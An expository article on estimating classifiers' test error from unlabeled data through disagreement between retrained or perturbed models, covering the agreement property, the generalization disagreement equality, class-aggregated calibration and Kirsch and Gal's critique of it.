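# Estimating generalization without labels from disagreement between retrained or perturbed models

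## What can disagreement between two models say about their errors?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". Engineers train one by collecting examples whose correct classes, or labels, are known and running an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, or weights, until its predictions fit those labels. The *training error* is the share of these examples that the trained model classifies wrongly. The *test error* is the share of new examples, drawn from a stated distribution, that it classifies wrongly. A distribution is a source of examples with a probability attached to each, such as everything a particular camera might photograph next year. The *generalization gap* is test error minus training error. A model that gets 2% of its training examples and 10% of new ones wrong has a gap of 8 percentage points.

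Measuring test error the ordinary way requires labeled examples that were not used in training. Inputs are usually easier to collect than labels. A camera in a forest takes thousands of pictures by itself, but somebody has to look at each one and name the animal. As Jiang and Baek (2022) note in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, good labels are usually costly, and a developer would rather use all of them for training. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, add that privacy can make test labels unavailable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, consider models already in use, where bad weather or an unfamiliar setting changes the incoming images, and labels for those images usually arrive late.

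The estimators covered here all compare two models' predictions on unlabeled inputs. If two models put the same photograph in different classes, at least one of them is wrong. The fraction of inputs on which they disagree therefore depends on their errors, but can be measured without labels. In experiments with image classifiers, which supply most of the evidence in this field, this fraction is often close to the test error, though the comparison itself does not guarantee that.

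### Test error and the gap

Disagreement tracks test error, not the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. The two are equal only when training error is zero. Much of the early work could treat them as the same because its models fit every training example, or nearly every one. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, point out that people commonly train on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, for a fixed budget and stop while the model still makes training errors. Continuing until training error reaches zero does not necessarily give the best model. For a model that stops early, training error must be subtracted from the estimate. If disagreement puts test error at 25% and the model gets 15% of its training examples wrong, the gap is 10 points. This step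 needs no new labels, since the training examples already have them.

Johnson and Zhang measure the gap in loss instead of error. A classifier normally outputs a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. With two classes, predictions that give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 both count as correct, so they have the same error, but their losses are 0.11 and 0.51. A result about the gap in loss therefore may not hold for the gap in error.

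### Where the second model comes from

A neural network's weights start at random values, and the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts them slightly after each small batch of randomly ordered examples. A second run with another random seed ends at different weights, and the resulting model gives different answers on some inputs. Jiang and colleagues separated the sources of this randomness by training pairs of models. Some pairs differed only in their starting weights, and others only in the order of the data. In further pairs, the two models were trained on samples with no example in common, with the same or different starting weights.

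The original method, from Nakkiran and Bansal's *Distributional Generalization* (2020), was to train each pair of classifiers on random disjoint subsets of one training set. This is a drawback when labels are scarce, because each model gets at most half of the labeled data. The comparison therefore estimates the error of a weaker model than the developer could have trained on all of it. Training both models on the full dataset avoids this problem, but models trained on identical examples may make identical mistakes.

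All of these are *retrained models*, and each requires a full training run. A *perturbed model* takes much less compute. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, take one trained model and, without retraining it, move its weights a small distance in whichever direction changes the outputs most. Unlike the disagreement between retrained models, the change in outputs depends on how far the researcher chose to move the weights, and it is zero if they don't move, however bad the model is. So it can at best be used to rank models, not to estimate their error rates.

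### Comparing classes or comparing probabilities

The simplest way to compare two models is by their *disagreement rate*, the share of unlabeled inputs on which they predict different classes. If they differ on 100 of 1,000 inputs, the disagreement rate is 10%.

Predicted probabilities carry more information, and the usual way to compare them is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two models that give class $k$ the probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$ on some input, it is

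$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If one model gives two classes probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. Swapping the models changes the result to 0.311. Both models predict the same class, so this example adds nothing to the disagreement rate. If the models instead give 0.51 and 0.49, and 0.49 and 0.51, they predict different classes, which counts as a full disagreement, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008.

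Johnson and Zhang describe the disagreement rate as what remains after rounding each prediction to complete certainty in its top class. Rounding has little effect when the models are confident but a large effect when they are not. Johnson and Zhang therefore expect the disagreement rate to differ most from the unrounded measure on complex data such as ImageNet, where it is harder to train a model to high confidence.

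A disagreement rate is in the same units as test error, so it might serve directly as an estimate of that error. An average KL divergence of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular error, and Johnson and Zhang use such averages only to compare training procedures and test whether a larger divergence goes with a larger generalization gap. However, KL divergence varies smoothly with the weights, so a training algorithm can minimize it. Kim and colleagues observe that a training algorithm can't do this with a count of differing classes.

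### From nothing to twice the error

Two models with the same test error $e$ can have any disagreement rate from 0 to $2e$ (as long as $2e$ is at most 1). They never disagree if they err on exactly the same inputs and give the same wrong answers. If they err on entirely different inputs, they disagree wherever either is wrong, which is a fraction $2e$ of all inputs. The rate can't be higher because every disagreement requires at least one error.

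Intuition gives little guidance on how often two models will agree, even when their accuracy is known. Nakkiran and Bansal imagine two classifiers that are each right half of the time on a ten-class problem. One might expect them to err independently. If their wrong answers also fall evenly on the nine other classes, they would agree on only about 28% of inputs: 25% where both are right and just under 3% where both choose the same wrong class. But one might also expect similar models to make similar mistakes, in which case they would agree on far more than half.

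Even with no assumptions, the average error of two models must be at least half their disagreement rate. For example, two models that differ on 20% of inputs have an average error of at least 10%. A low disagreement rate doesn't show whether the models are accurate, because it can come from two excellent models or from two poor ones that make the same mistakes.

### The part that shared errors play

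An exact account needs only some bookkeeping. For any two models, every input falls into one of four groups: both models are right; exactly one is wrong (call the probability of this $a$); both are wrong and give the same wrong class ($b$); or both are wrong and give different wrong classes ($c$). The models disagree when exactly one is wrong, and also when they are wrong in different ways, so the disagreement rate is

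$$D=a+c.$$

For the mean error of the two models, an input with one wrong answer counts half and an input with two wrong answers counts in full:

$$\bar e=\tfrac{a}{2}+b+c.$$

Subtracting gives

$$D-\bar e=\tfrac{a}{2}-b.$$

The disagreement rate minus the mean error equals half the probability that exactly one model is wrong, minus the probability that both give the same wrong answer. Inputs on which the models give different wrong answers cancel, because they add equally to the disagreement rate and the mean error. This identity is exact and holds for any number of classes and any two models, retrained or not.

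With two classes there is only one way to be wrong, so $c$ is zero and everything turns on how many errors the models share. Here is the arithmetic for two models that each have a test error of 10%:

| Errors shared with the other model | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| One in ten (independent errors) | 1% | 18% | 18% |
| Half | 5% | 10% | 10% |
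| All | 10% | 0% | 0% |

When two binary classifiers each have a 10% error rate, their disagreement rate equals their error rate only if they share exactly half of their errors. That is five times the overlap that independent errors would produce, so independence cannot explain the equality. With more classes, the condition is that both models give the same wrong answer half as often as exactly one of them is wrong. For instance, among 1,000 images, each model might be wrong on 100: 40 where only it is wrong, 40 where both give the same wrong class, and 20 where they give different wrong classes. They then disagree on 40 + 40 + 20 = 100 images, or 10%, which equals each model's error rate.

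For two classes, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, write the agreement rate as one minus the two models' error rates, plus twice the probability that both err. Chen and colleagues express the same relation in terms of the covariance between the two models' errors. For more than two classes, their version gives only upper and lower bounds, because it accounts for whether each model erred but not which wrong class it chose.

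### Why the shared errors stay hidden

Unlabeled data cannot reveal $b$, because an input on which both models give the same wrong answer looks exactly like one on which both are right. A million more unlabeled inputs would determine the disagreement rate to within a fraction of a percent, but would not show how many of the agreements are mistaken. KL divergence has the same limitation, since two models that both give probability 0.99 to the same wrong class can have a divergence of zero.

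Adding more models does not help by itself either. Platanios and colleagues counted the equations and unknowns for the two-class case, where each observable agreement rate gives one equation. Two models have one agreement rate and three unknowns (two individual error rates and one joint error rate). Three models have four agreement rates and seven unknowns. In general, $N$ models give $N$ fewer equations than unknowns.

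Something has to be assumed to close it. One classic assumption is that the models err independently, and Platanios and colleagues show that three classifiers then suffice to recover all the error rates exactly, provided each does better than chance. For three classifiers that agree pairwise on 82% of inputs, the solution is a 10% error for each. But suppose that the true errors are 10% and each pair shares half of them. Every pair then agrees on 90% of inputs, and the same formula returns an error of 5.3%. Someone who assumed instead that disagreement equals error would look at the same 90% and answer 10%, correctly this time. The data cannot settle which of them is right. (Platanios and colleagues were well aware that independence seldom holds. Their own method looks for the least dependent errors that fit the observed agreement rates, which is a milder assumption but still an assumption.)

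Models do share errors in practice, often many of them. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared networks trained on ImageNet and found that their errors generally overlapped very heavily, even between networks of different design. A language model can also repeat its own error when the form of a question changes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two language models on questions with the options reordered or the wording changed. The models were consistent but wrong on about 5% of examples, and in 77.7% of those cases the model kept giving the same specific wrong answer.

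Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. This rate was higher for more accurate models. The figures do not carry over to retrained image classifiers, because these models are different products rather than reruns of one training procedure, but they do show how far an estimate based on disagreement can miss. Two of the models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They agreed even more often across all the questions, so using their disagreement rate to estimate their error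 rate would give about 0.1%. Such close agreement suggests that the two models may have a common origin, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

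## How closely does disagreement between retrained models match test error?

Unlabeled inputs cannot show how many errors two models share, so researchers have had to check the disagreement rate against test sets whose labels they know. The procedure is short:

1. Train a model in the usual way.
2. Run the same training procedure again with another random seed or another training sample.
3. Give both models the same unlabeled inputs, drawn from the distribution of interest, and record the class that each one predicts.
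4. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the estimate of test error.

Disagreement must be measured on inputs that neither model was trained on. If both models fit their shared training examples perfectly, they agree on all of them, so the estimated error is zero whatever their test error.

### Separate training samples

Nakkiran and Bansal conjectured an "agreement property", in which a classifier's test accuracy is close to the probability that it agrees with a second classifier trained in the same way on a separate sample. Equivalently, its test error is close to the probability that the two classifiers disagree.

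Nakkiran and Bansal tested whether disagreement matches test error for three kinds of classifier. The neural networks were ResNet18s, a common 18-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of very small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each network in a pair received up to 25,000 of the 50,000 training images. Kernel machines, which compare a new input with the training examples using a fixed formula for similarity, classified CIFAR-10 images and small pictures of clothing. Decision trees, which apply a series of tests to an input's features, were trained on 92 tasks from a public repository of tabular data. Disagreement approximately matched test error throughout, even for classifiers with high test error, though some of the kernel machines deviated slightly.

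All of these classifiers had zero or nearly zero training error, and Nakkiran and Bansal did not expect the underlying conjecture to hold for models with higher training error. They also left open which classifiers and distributions it covers.

Disagreement can closely match test error on average over a test set and still be a poor estimate of the chance of error on a particular input. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 5,000 pairs of kernel machines on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per machine. Over the whole test set, agreement and accuracy differed by only 0.8 percentage points. But for a single image, the probability that two machines agreed and the probability that one was right differed by 13.3 points on average. The machines agreed more often than they were right on some images and less often on others, so the differences nearly canceled over the whole test set.

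### A proof for nearest neighbors

Nakkiran and Bansal proved the property for one classifier, 1-nearest-neighbor, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. Its accuracy is the probability that a new input has the same label as its nearest neighbor in the training sample. For two such classifiers trained on separate samples, the agreement rate is the probability that the input's nearest neighbors in the two samples have the same label. The proof assumes that an input paired with its neighbor has almost the same distribution as the two neighbors paired with each other. If the probabilities that these distributions give to any event differ by at most $\delta$, then accuracy and agreement also differ by at most $\delta$.

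This condition is demanding, and it fails even in a simple case. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line, with one class to the left of some point and the other to the right. Each nearest-neighbor classifier places its boundary slightly too far to one side or the other. Its test error is proportional to the distance between its boundary and the true one, and the disagreement rate is proportional to the distance between the two classifiers' boundaries. For large samples, the distance between the classifiers' boundaries is on average 1.5 times the distance from either one to the true boundary, so disagreement overestimates test error by half. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the property in classifiers generally, or even in every nearest-neighbor classifier.

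### The same training data

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the estimate is still accurate when both models train on the same data. They trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), stopping when training accuracy reached 100%. They also tried other convolutional networks and simpler fully connected ones. They varied the network's width, the learning rate, the batch size and other settings. The two models in a pair differed in their training data, their starting weights, both, or only the order of the data.

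Disagreement slightly overestimated test error when the two models were trained on separate data, with test error typically between 90% and 100% of the disagreement rate. When they were trained on the same data, test error was typically between 100% and 130% of the disagreement rate, so disagreement underestimated test error but did not fall far below it. Disagreement also tracked fairly small differences in test error between configurations, whereas Nakkiran and Bansal had mostly produced larger differences by changing the size of the training sample.

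Jiang and colleagues summarized the CIFAR-10 results with two measures, $R^2$ and Kendall's $\tau$. $R^2$ measures correlation and is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line, so an estimate that was always 30% too low could still score 1. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of configurations that disagreement orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. Some configurations used data augmentation, which means they trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images.

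| Difference between the two models | $R^2$, all | $R^2$, augmented | $R^2$, not augmented | $\tau$, all | $\tau$, augmented | $\tau$, not augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.829 | 0.752 |
| Data only | 0.998 | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Starting weights only | 0.983 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.858 | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| Data order only | 0.941 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.807 | 0.626 | 0.582 |

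The figures for all models together somewhat overstate how well disagreement ranks models, because augmentation has a large effect on test error. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) reports that removing augmentation from a CIFAR-10 training procedure raised the error from 5.6% to 12.5%. The configurations therefore tend to fall into two groups, with and without augmentation, and any measure that separates them will score well overall. A developer who has already decided to use augmentation needs to compare models within one group. There, a $\tau$ of 0.626 means that disagreement orders about 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

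### The shortfall and its sampling error

In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet18s on just 10,000 images, without augmentation, and averaged the results over 100 models:

| Difference between the two models | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
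| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

With shared data, disagreement falls about 3 points short on CIFAR-10 and about 9 points short on CIFAR-100. Chance in the choice of test images cannot account for this. A proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent inputs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a disagreement rate of 0.307 on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, this is

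$$\sqrt{\frac{0.307\times 0.693}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0046,$$

or about half a percentage point. The test error comes from the same images and has sampling error of its own, but the standard error of the difference between the two rates is at most 0.0058, whatever the pattern of shared errors. The shortfall of 0.030 is more than five times that. With only 1,000 images, the standard error of the disagreement rate would be about 1.5 points, and a shortfall of 3 points would be hard to tell from noise.

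More unlabeled images reduce only this part of the uncertainty. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, make the same distinction for ordinary test scores. A larger test set reduces the noise from the choice of examples, but only more training runs reduce the noise from random seeds. Adding images or training runs does not remove a systematic shortfall.

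### Why shared data lowers disagreement

Every training sample is unrepresentative in some way. If 10,000 images happen to include almost no white cats, both models trained on them are likely to misclassify white cats, often as the same other animal. Separate samples have different gaps, so when each model is trained on its own sample, more of the resulting errors show up as disagreement.

The small size of the effect is harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, disagreement falls only from 34.8% to 30.7% when the models share their data. Data order does not seem to be the reason, because runs that differ only in their starting weights disagree just as much as runs that see the same images in different orders. Jiang and colleagues had considered whether different orders act like separate samples, since the runs start out on different images and those first steps might largely determine the result.

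Training seems to amplify almost any early difference. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on CIFAR-10 with the same starting weights and randomness, but changed one model's weights by a tiny amount (of size $10^{-7}$) partway through. If they made the change early, before about step 2,500 for one of the networks tested, the two models later disagreed on many test images. Later changes had far less effect. Jordan also confirmed an earlier finding that training is extremely sensitive to its starting point, although the result depended on how long training lasted. In the earlier study, changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much variation as a new seed. This sensitivity would explain why it hardly matters which source of randomness differs between two runs, but not why the resulting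 models disagree at a rate close to their test error.

### One pair of models

The calibration-based explanation that Jiang and colleagues offer for the match concerns averages over many training runs. Disagreement between any one pair of models could still be anywhere from zero to twice the pair's test error, so it is surprising that a single pair's disagreement was usually close to its test error.

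Jiang and colleagues compared disagreement between one pair of models with the average over four pairs, using CIFAR-10 models trained without data augmentation that differed only in their starting weights. The extra pairs barely improved the correlation with test error, but they reduced the gap between disagreement and test error from 11.2% to 3.4% of the average of the two. For a model with a test error of 20%, the estimate would be off by roughly 0.7 percentage points instead of 2.2. One pair may be enough to rank configurations, but someone who needs the actual error rate has good reason to use more.

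Their theory gives little help here. They suppose that no two models disagree on more than $\kappa$ times the sum of their test errors, with $\kappa$ between ½ and 1. If average disagreement equals the average test error $\bar e$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)\le 2\kappa^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)+(4\kappa^2-1)\,\bar e^{\,2},$$

where $D$ is the disagreement rate of a random pair and $e$ is the test error of a random model. The assumption always holds for $\kappa=1$, but the bound then allows a standard deviation larger than the test error itself. Even $\kappa=0.55$ allows one of about 46% of the test error in the CIFAR-10 experiment above. The observed standard deviation for models with different starting weights was 2.2 points, or about 7% of their disagreement rate.

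Jordan's experiments help explain why single pairs work. Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Test error on the 10,000 test images varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Most of that variation was specific to those test images, and Jordan estimated a standard deviation of only 0.033 points on the whole distribution. Whether a run misclassified one image had almost no bearing on whether it misclassified another. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would be right on both, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Two runs can still share many errors, because some images are hard for every run. If disagreements on different images are similarly independent, a pair's disagreement rate is an average over thousands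 of nearly independent events, so it should vary little between pairs.

That account fits thoroughly trained networks best. Jiang and colleagues' models, trained on 10,000 images, had test errors with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, more than ten times what Jordan found. Jordan also fine-tuned two language models 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of the true error was 0.21 points for the smaller model, BERT-base, but 2.08 points for BERT-large. When runs differ that much in error, the error of one run predicts the error of another less accurately.

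### Evidence from later work

Jordan's data also contain an indirect check of the match between disagreement and error. Take a task with two classes, and suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of runs misclassify image $i$. Two runs disagree on that image with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of test error between runs is

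$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)=\frac{D}{2n},$$

where $D$ is now the average disagreement rate on the $n$ test images. Jordan predicted the same variance as $e/2n$, using test error where this formula has disagreement. The prediction was very accurate ($R^2=0.996$) on 511 two-class tasks, which Jordan made by dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in every possible way. It could hardly have worked so well if disagreement and test error had been far apart.

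For the original ten-class task, Jordan's figures are less conclusive. They imply that exactly one of two runs is wrong on about 4.2% of images and that both are wrong on about 3.5%. Disagreement must therefore be between 4.2% and 7.7%. The test error of 5.6% is within that range, but disagreement could be as much as a quarter lower than test error.

Most of this evidence comes from small images, and even there the match is uneven. Jiang and colleagues found a larger gap between disagreement and test error for fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, though the gap disappeared when they cut the training set to 2,000 examples. Johnson and Zhang later found that the equality fails on ImageNet, and Jiang and colleagues got mixed results on drawings and photographs when the training and test images differed in style. Nobody seems to have directly replicated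 the result on current models. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, cite it when they define the disagreement rate, but they use the rate to track how training runs diverge and do not compare it with test error.

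## Why would disagreement equal error, and what must be assumed?

Jiang and colleagues gave the match between disagreement and test error a precise form, the *generalization disagreement equality*. Take a training procedure with some randomness in it, such as the random seed, and run it twice independently to get two models, $h$ and $h'$. The equality holds on a distribution if, averaged over all such runs,

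$$\mathbb{E}_{h,h'}\big[\text{disagreement rate of } h \text{ and } h'\big]=\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\text{test error of } h\big].$$

Disagreement provably equals error if the models that the procedure produces are, taken together, well calibrated. The proof uses no facts about neural networks, and it holds for any source of randomness. The test inputs may come from a different distribution than the training data, as long as calibration holds on the test distribution.

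### The ensemble of retrained models

If we ran the procedure a very large number of times and gave all the resulting models the same photograph, the share of models that predict class $k$ would be the *ensemble's* confidence in that class, written $\tilde h_k(x)$. For example, if 80% of them predict "cat", the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is 0.8. Only each model's top class counts, not the probabilities it outputs.

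The ensemble is calibrated if classes with confidence $q$ turn out to be correct a fraction $q$ of the time. For every class $k$ and every $q$,

$$P\big(Y=k \mid \tilde h_k(X)=q\big)=q,$$

where $Y$ is the true class of a random input $X$. For instance, of all the photographs that 80% of the models call cats, 80% must really be cats. The condition is about groups of photographs. It does not require the models to be equally reliable on each one.

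### The proof for two classes

Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and take all the inputs on which the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is $q$. Two independent runs disagree on such an input if the first predicts "cat" and the second "dog", or the reverse. The probability of this is

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

The expected test error of a random run on the same inputs is also $2q(1-q)$. By calibration, a fraction $q$ of these inputs are cats, and the run misclassifies each with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ are dogs, and it misclassifies each with probability $q$. Every input belongs to one such group, so expected disagreement equals expected error over the whole distribution.

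With $q=0.8$ and 1,000 photographs, there are 800 cats and 200 dogs. An average run misclassifies 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, which is 160 of each, so its error is 320 out of 1,000, or 0.32. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32. The error and disagreement rates are equal because, within each group of a calibrated ensemble, the true labels have the same distribution as the predictions of one more run. Comparing a model with a second run therefore gives the same mismatch rate, on average, as comparing it with the true labels.

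If only 700 of the 1,000 photographs are cats, the ensemble is overconfident. An average run now misclassifies 140 cats and 240 dogs, so its error is 0.38. Disagreement is still 0.32, since it does not depend on the labels. If the true fraction of cats is $r$ instead of $q$, the general formula is

$$\text{error}-\text{disagreement}=(q-r)(2q-1).$$

Miscalibration creates no gap between disagreement and error where the models split evenly, and it creates the largest gap where they are nearly unanimous. If all the models agree on a group of inputs and are wrong on 10% of it, those mistakes add 10 points to the group's error and nothing to its disagreement. These are the identical wrong answers that make disagreement lower than error in the exact identity for two models. They also explain why disagreement is too low when models share their training data, because the ensemble is then too confident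 in mistakes caused by the shared sample.

### An average model, not the majority vote

The theorem concerns the average error of individual models. A majority vote across the models is usually more accurate. In the calibrated example, the majority vote labels all 1,000 photographs as cats and is wrong on 200 of them, an error of 20%, while the average model's error is 32%. The disagreement rate would therefore overestimate the majority vote's error by 12 percentage points. Under the same calibration assumption, the right estimate for the majority vote is one minus the ensemble's average confidence in its top class, which here is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

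### More than two classes

For any number of classes, the expected error and the expected disagreement are

$$\text{error}=\mathbb{E}\sum_k \mathbf{1}[Y=k]\,\big(1-\tilde h_k(X)\big),\qquad \text{disagreement}=\mathbb{E}\sum_k \tilde h_k(X)\,\big(1-\tilde h_k(X)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[Y=k]$ is 1 if the true class is $k$ and 0 otherwise. Calibration makes them equal, because among inputs with $\tilde h_k(X)=q$ the average of $\mathbf{1}[Y=k]$ is $q$.

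The factor $1-q$ is the same for every class, so it is enough for calibration to hold after pooling the classes. Jiang and colleagues call this weaker condition *class-aggregated calibration*:

$$\frac{\sum_k P\big(Y=k,\ \tilde h_k(X)=q\big)}{\sum_k P\big(\tilde h_k(X)=q\big)}=q \quad\text{for every } q.$$

Suppose models classify photographs as cats or dogs. In one group of photographs, 80% of the models call each one a cat, and 70% are cats. In a second group of the same size, 80% of the models call each one a dog, and 90% are dogs. The ensemble is then right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, although it is miscalibrated for each class. A single model's expected error is 0.38 on the first group and 0.26 on the second. The mean is 0.32, which equals the disagreement rate. In the CIFAR experiments, calibration curves for single classes were erratic, but curves pooled across classes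 were close to the ideal.

The most common measure of calibration uses only the class with the highest confidence, which is not enough to guarantee that disagreement equals error. Suppose that for each animal in a group, 60% of models predict cat, 40% predict dog and none predict fox, while 60% of the animals are cats and 40% are foxes. The 60% confidence in "cat" is correct, but two models disagree on 48% of the animals on average, and the average model is wrong on 64%.

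### How far calibration can be off

Real ensembles are never perfectly calibrated, so Jiang and colleagues defined the *class-aggregated calibration error* (CACE) to measure the deviation:

$$\mathrm{CACE}=\int_0^1\Big|\sum_k P\big(Y=k,\ \tilde h_k(X)=q\big)-q\sum_k P\big(\tilde h_k(X)=q\big)\Big|\,dq.$$

The estimate of CACE uses every pair of a test image and a class, sorted into ten bins by the ensemble's confidence in that class for that image. The gap in each bin is the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of pairs in which the class was the true one. CACE is the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the number of pairs in its bin and divided by the number of images.

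The theorem then becomes a bound:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}]\,\big|\le \mathrm{CACE}.$$

The bound follows from subtracting the formula for disagreement from the formula for error. The difference is the signed miscalibration at each $q$, multiplied by $1-q$ and summed over $q$. Ignoring the signs and dropping the factor $1-q$ can only make the total larger, sometimes much larger. In the example with 700 cats, the ensemble's confidence is off by 0.1 for "cat" and by 0.1 for "dog", so CACE is 0.2, but error and disagreement differ by only 0.06. Keeping the factor would halve the bound in this case, but Jiang and colleagues found the simpler measure more intuitive.

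Here are the measured values for ensembles of 100 ResNet18s, each trained on 10,000 images:

| Difference between the models | CIFAR-10: error vs. disagreement | CIFAR-10: CACE | CIFAR-100: error vs. disagreement | CIFAR-100: CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.130 |
| Data only | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.135 |
| Starting weights only | 0.030 | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.382 |
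| Data order only | 0.033 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.393 |

CACE is higher where the difference between disagreement and error is larger, which supports the explanation. Models trained on the same data are worse calibrated and also have a larger difference. But the bound is a weak guarantee, since on CIFAR-10 it is three to four times the actual difference. Models that differ only in their starting weights disagree on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images, so the bound places their error between 20.9% and 40.5%. On CIFAR-100, the range is 21% to 98%.

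CACE rises steeply in small ensembles, to between 0.21 and 0.28 with five models and between 0.42 and 0.46 with two. Two models can only give confidences of 0, ½ and 1, and when both give the same answer the ensemble's confidence is 1, however hard the image is. A single pair can still be used, because the theorem requires calibration of the full ensemble of possible runs, and the pair's disagreement is a sample from that ensemble.

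Calibration is not necessary for the equality either. Jiang and colleagues gave a two-class example where the ensemble's confidence in the first class is 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.2 on the other half, so expected disagreement is 0.25. If the first class is correct for 25% of the inputs in the first half and none in the second, the expected error is also 0.25, even though the ensemble is badly calibrated.

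### Kirsch and Gal's reply

The theorem replaces the question of why disagreement matches error with the question of why ensembles are calibrated. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) argues that this replacement achieves less than it seems to, because class-aggregated calibration is such a strong assumption that the equality follows almost immediately.

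Their proof uses two random quantities. The first, $S$, is the share of models that predict the true class of a random input. Its average is the expected accuracy. The second, $T$, is the share of all models that make the same prediction as a randomly chosen model on a random input. Its average is the expected rate of agreement between two models. Class-aggregated calibration is equivalent to $S$ and $T$ having the same distribution. If they do, their averages are equal, so expected accuracy equals expected agreement. CACE is the total absolute difference between the two distributions, so it cannot exceed 2. Jiang and colleagues had given the number of classes as its upper limit.

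The average of $T$ does not involve the true labels. It is the accuracy the models would have if the labels followed the ensemble's confidences, so Kirsch and Gal describe expected disagreement as the ensemble's *predicted error*. In the example with confidence 0.8, the predicted error is 0.32 whether 800 or 700 of the photographs are cats. The equality holds when the predicted error matches the actual error.

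Their main objection is that the reasoning is circular in practice. To know that disagreement is close to test error, a developer has to know that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Checking this requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the test error directly. The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from data where it has already been checked.

To test that assumption, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 Wide ResNets with 28 layers each on CIFAR-10. They tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They started with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added images with more disagreement. As they did, CACE and two other measures of calibration error rose on both datasets, and all three were higher on CINIC-10. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet with five pretrained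 networks.

But the test error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, and the difference between the two leveled off. A shortage of uncertain images could have produced this plateau by chance, but Kirsch and Gal ruled this out because, on CINIC-10, their first group had about 50,000 images and each later step added about 10,000. They concluded that retrained networks show a striking regularity, but that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it.

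These results are stronger evidence against CACE than against using disagreement to estimate error. CACE sums absolute deviations, so it can grow even while overconfidence on some images continues to cancel underconfidence on others. It remains unclear why they cancel so well.

### The authors' concession

After reading a preprint of the critique, Jiang and colleagues added a discussion of the circularity problem to the final version of their paper. They concede that they have no theory of when to expect good calibration. They also write that if nobody knows whether calibration holds in a given setting, checking it would require labeled test data, which would defeat the purpose of the method. They defend the method by arguing that it seems safe to assume calibration when test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

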